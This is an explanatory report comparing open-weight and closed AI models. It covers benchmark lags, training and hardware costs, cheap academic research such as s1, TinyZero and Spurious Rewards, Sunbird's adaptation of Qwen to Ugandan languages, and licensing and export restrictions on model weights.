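Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On those in DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models that were two months old. On CAISI's, it performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4-Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one mathematics contest, 97% to 92%, but lost to it on PortBench, 44% to 60%. CAISI has never published PortBench, so developers cannot train a model on its problems or close imitations of them. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it is less likely to have picked ones that would make DeepSeek look bad.

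*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern more widely, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own four-month estimate may be too low. The private tests are probably the better guide for someone who wants a model to do unfamiliar work.

The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of its data, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Over the same period, open models trailed by an average of eight points on the index, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart by OpenAI.

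The lag also grows between open-weight releases, so it looks smallest when measured on release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, according to Raschka. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Some widely quoted figures compare countries instead of licences. Epoch AI, for example, found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

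### Is the gap closing?

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks cheaper training reduces the advantage of those with the most compute. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the first reliable agent. Catching up took about half as long in each era as in the one before. At the start of each era, a leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, and then the others work out how to copy it.

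A trend across three eras is short, and other measurements disagree with it. AISI found that the lag in cyber tasks had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025. But Epoch's average for all tasks rose from three months to four, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that CAISI's results show the gap widening. Raschka's measure shows no steady decline either. It puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in 2024, R1 at 130, Kimi K3 at 95 and K3.1 Pro at 64. Open models have improved enormously since R1 without overtaking the leaders or falling years behind. That looks more like the performance effect than convergence, because if followers were simply approaching a ceiling, the gap should be shrinking.

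When AI progress speeds up, a lab can also cut its lag in months and still be further behind in capability. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now".

### Models that nobody outside can test

All of these figures use the best closed models that evaluators can get, but the laboratories have better ones. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class. Chinese developers also take time to release their models, so only the difference between the delays adds to the lag. If the American companies wait a few months longer than Moonshot, a measured lag of three months could easily be a real lag of six.

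The delay matters most when a private model represents a large advance. AISI called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and cautioned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. Kimi K3 launched about three months after those two models, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber tasks. It had beaten the newest American models at building web interfaces, and its launch drew headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

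### Cheaper at the same level of capability

An open model that lags by several months may still be worth choosing if it costs much less. CAISI compared how much V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, cost to run on problems that both solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its relative cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

For this comparison, CAISI removed every American model that performed significantly worse than V4-Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This excluded the more expensive models, against which DeepSeek's savings would have been greatest. AISI compared V4-Pro with one of these, Opus 4.5, on cyber tasks that both solved every time. Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28.

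In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek has a modest advantage for a customer who only wants the cheapest adequate model, but a customer who has been paying for Opus can save far more by switching. CAISI's result also shows that the leading companies use efficiency gains to make cheap models as well as better flagships, so a Chinese company can't assume that the low end of the market is uncontested.

### Followers with large budgets

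The access effect is visible in the training figures. V4-Pro performed as well as GPT-5 in CAISI's tests. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train V4-Pro, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, again speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. If that estimate is right, DeepSeek reached the same level eight months later with about a seventh of the compute.

But DeepSeek kept up partly by using more compute, three times as much for V4-Pro as for V3. So did Moonshot, whose K3 is among the largest open-weight models ever made. The lags in the table are for companies like these, which can spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run and have experienced engineers to manage it. They don't show how far behind a developer with a fixed budget of $1 million would be. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, such a developer would still be about five years behind if it trained its own model,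 but only months behind if it downloaded one.

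## What academics and poorer countries can do with open weights

A university that downloads a model still needs hardware to use it, and how much depends on what its researchers want to do. Running the model takes the least compute, and studying its inner workings takes about as much. Fine-tuning it can take many times more, and training a new frontier model takes more than almost any university has.

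### Hardware for each activity

Memory is usually the main obstacle to running these models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. The same model fits on a high-end gaming card when compressed to around four bits per parameter.

DeepSeek V4-Pro takes up 865 gigabytes, even though DeepSeek already stores the experts, which make up most of the model, as 4-bit numbers. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Interconnected. A mixture-of-experts model still needs all its experts in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

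Fine-tuning all of a model's weights usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the training program stores each weight, how it should change, and running averages of its past changes. Researchers can avoid most of this memory use with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
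| Size of the weights | 64 GB | 865 GB | 1.56 TB |
| H200s needed to hold them | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Memory to fine-tune every weight | about 0.5 TB | about 26 TB | about 45 TB |
| H200s needed for that | 4 | about 180 | about 320 |

These are minimums, since the text a model is processing also takes up memory. Servers usually have eight chips, so in practice V4-Pro needs one server and K3 needs two. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, a server costs about $140,000 a year to rent. A well-funded department could pay that, but many universities could not.

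Researchers study a model's inner workings by recording the numbers that pass between its layers, or by changing those numbers and seeing how the answer changes. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally allow this at any price, so open weights make the most difference for this kind of research.

Open weights are least useful to anyone who wants to train a new frontier model. By the earlier estimate, pre-training V4-Pro took about 7.9 million GPU hours, or 113 years on one eight-chip server.

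### Research on a small budget

Researchers can still do a lot with a 32-billion-parameter model and a few hours of compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) turned a Qwen model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. They had a Google Gemini model write step-by-step solutions to more than 50,000 questions, then kept the best 1,000. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU hours. The software developer Simon Willison, in *S1*, gives the cost as $6. At $2 per GPU hour, it would be about $14.

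They also found a simple way to control how long the model reasons. If it reasons too long, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. If it stops too soon, the program removes that marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. With both changes, the model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 8 to 17, and its GPQA score from 49% to 60%.

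The $6, like R1's $294,000, covers only the last step of a long process. Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen, and Google to train the model that wrote the solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in Qwen's weights. R1 at least removed the need for a closed model as the teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the next version, s1.1, used solutions from R1 instead of Gemini.

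Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the core of R1's reinforcement learning for less than $30 in January 2025. Their project, TinyZero, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check each answer, so nobody had to write worked examples. The model learned to try a combination, check it, and try another if it failed. TinyZero reproduced DeepSeek's method on one narrow game, and its model was far less capable than R1.

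### Copying a large model works better than training a small one alone

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could learn to reason as well by itself as it could from R1. The first version of its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models that started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. DeepSeek trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and distilled the other from R1 using 800,000 examples.

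| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled model won on all four tests, by 26 points on AIME, though it scored lower than R1 on every test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond today's best models "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning". This supports both sides of the argument over concentration, because a small laboratory can get most of R1's ability cheaply, but only after someone with a large cluster has trained R1.

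The experiment compared only one reinforcement learning recipe with one set of examples, so better recipes may have narrowed the gap since. DeepSeek also found that reinforcement learning improved the distilled models further, so a small laboratory could still build on them.

### Results that hold only for Qwen

Cheap experiments can also give misleading results, especially when most researchers use the same model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 other problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

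| Which answers the program rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected incorrect ones | 24.1 |
| Random ones, with a 50% chance each | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They did little for Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

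Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen's habit, from before the experiment, of working through problems by writing Python code, which it had no way to run. Its answers were right 61% of the time when it did this and 28% when it didn't. During training, even with useless rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards could do this because the training algorithm limits how much each update can change the model, and the revised paper shows that this limit favours behaviour that is already common.

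The gains also depend on the test. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than any of the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This suggests much of the apparent improvement on older problems wouldn't help with new ones.

Even the size of the original effect is in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that this paper and several similar ones had understated the models' starting scores. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards* gives the corrected starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%, and says some of the gain survives. If the final scores are right, random rewards added about 6 points and correct ones about 14. The effect is then much smaller, but random rewards still shouldn't help at all.

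Later papers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen test problems during its original training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the models that seem to switch them from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems presumed new to Qwen, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so outsiders can't check directly whether it includes the test problems.

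This matters for the cheap results above because s1 and TinyZero both used Qwen. Shao and colleagues repeated two other published methods that had worked well on Qwen and found that they often failed on other model families. A laboratory that tests an idea only on Qwen, the most downloaded family, may be measuring the effect of Alibaba's training data. Repeating the experiment on Llama and OLMo, whose weights are also free, costs little.

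### Adapting Qwen to Ugandan languages

Uganda has about 40 languages, and large AI companies have little commercial reason to support most of them. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI adapted two Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, to nearly all of these languages.

Collecting text was the hard part. Sunbird used existing web text, news and translations, including Bible translations in 28 languages, but much of what people have written in Ugandan languages isn't online, so staff scanned out-of-print books, textbooks and dictionaries. They also transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local station, Simba FM, with a speech-recognition model they had trained on ten Ugandan languages. For languages with little text, they produced more by translating from English with a separate program. After removing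 repeated text, they had about 750 million characters.

Training the larger model on this text took about 8 hours on eight H200s, and training the smaller one took 6 hours on four. That is 88 GPU hours in total, or $176 at $2 per GPU hour. Sunbird then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on about 3,000 instructions, mostly translations. Finally, it trained them on pairs of good and bad answers, because the early versions sometimes repeated themselves endlessly or made things up.

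Most of the languages had no suitable test, so Sunbird made one with Makerere University. Professional translators translated 100 sentences, ranging from bank conversations to farming advice, into the 31 languages for which the team could find a translator. The scores below measure, from 0 to 1, how closely a model's translation matches the translator's, letter by letter.

| Model | Into English | From English |
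|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | 0.435 | 0.357 |
| Sunflower 14B | 0.419 | 0.366 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0.308 | 0.237 |

Sunflower was the best model in 24 of the 31 languages. The adaptation doubled the score of the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which averaged 0.192 over both translation directions. Sunflower's lead over Gemini is less secure, because Gemini was about level with both Sunflower models when translating from English on BLEU, a common measure that compares words instead of letters.

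Sunflower did much worse on general knowledge. On multiple-choice questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, the larger model scored 41.7%, compared with 28.2% for the original Qwen3 and 64.8% for GPT-4o. It could also answer in the wrong language, such as Acholi when asked a question in the related language Dopadhola. Sunbird's few hours of training improved the model's grasp of the languages but couldn't make up for a weaker base model.

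### What poorer countries still lack

Sunbird spent very little on compute, so chips didn't limit the project. It depended on people who spoke the languages, a radio station willing to share its recordings, and grants from the Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre. Akera and colleagues argue that teams in any country could follow the same steps. They probably could where similar staff, funding and text exist, but it would be much harder for a language that people rarely write down or broadcast.

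Chips and power matter more once many people want to use a model. An eight-chip server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and needs cooling and a reliable electricity supply. A local organisation can avoid running its own server by renting chips abroad, but it has to keep paying in foreign currency, and the bill grows with every user.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing services, so it has little reason to exaggerate this. But people who use DeepSeek's free chatbot don't need the open weights. They get cheap access to a good model through the company's servers, and still depend on the company. In Sunbird's test, DeepSeek's model was also worse than GPT-4o and Gemini at understanding Ugandan languages, so DeepSeek may not be the most useful service for people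 who speak them, even though it is the most affordable.

### Open weights and discoveries at the frontier

Whether academics can do frontier science with open weights depends on what counts as frontier science. *Spurious Rewards* used 7-billion-parameter models, but its warning applies to anyone who trains models by reinforcement learning, including the largest companies. Research into how models work, how they fail and how to test them often doesn't need the best model available. But some behaviour appears only in larger models, and a university that can't run V4-Pro can't study it in that model.

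Using AI to make discoveries in other fields is harder with an older or smaller model. In October 2026, unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, and held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model had found the core algorithm without human input.

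No open-weight model seems to have produced a result of similar importance so far. The best closed models are months ahead and some remain private, so their owners can try problems like this first. Academics didn't make the discovery, but they could work on it as soon as the companies published it. Within days, outside researchers had posted simpler proofs, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

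### Dependence on publishers and governments

All of this work starts from a model that somebody else chose to publish, and publishers have begun to attach conditions. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if its total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Willison (2026) points out that the licence for the earlier K2 had no such rule. It only required large commercial users to display the model's name.

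Universities can still download, modify and fine-tune Moonshot's K3, and companies can use it internally, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). But a university without two spare servers has to rent K3 from a hosting company. R1's licence let anyone host the model without paying DeepSeek, but Moonshot can ask hosting companies above a certain threshold for a share of revenue. Interconnected says the threshold is so low that almost every hosting company exceeds it, and Huxiu reports that Moonshot has discussed a share of as much as 30% with Microsoft and DigitalOcean.

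Licence terms are looser for the models that small laboratories can run. Alibaba restricts the large Qwen3.8-Max but offers the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro. Moonshot also still releases the weights of its best models, most recently K3.1 Pro, which it calls its flagship, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

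Governments can also restrict the release of open weights. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Researchers abroad could therefore keep using existing models, but future models would still need a licence, which officials could refuse.

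In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies can request exceptions and that the order doesn't apply to national security systems. The order doesn't ban DeepSeek's models in universities or private companies, but it does cover outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase that EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) highlights. A company that hopes to sell to the government therefore has a reason to avoid DeepSeek's weights altogether, and it might wonder whether the order also covers a Qwen model distilled from R1.

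None of these measures can recall weights already downloaded. Copies of R1, V4-Pro and Qwen3 are on machines around the world, and their licences let people keep sharing them. If Alibaba withheld the weights of all its future models, as it has with Qwen4-Max, Sunbird could still run and improve Sunflower. But Sunflower would be built on a 2025 base model and would fall further behind each time a closed model improved.
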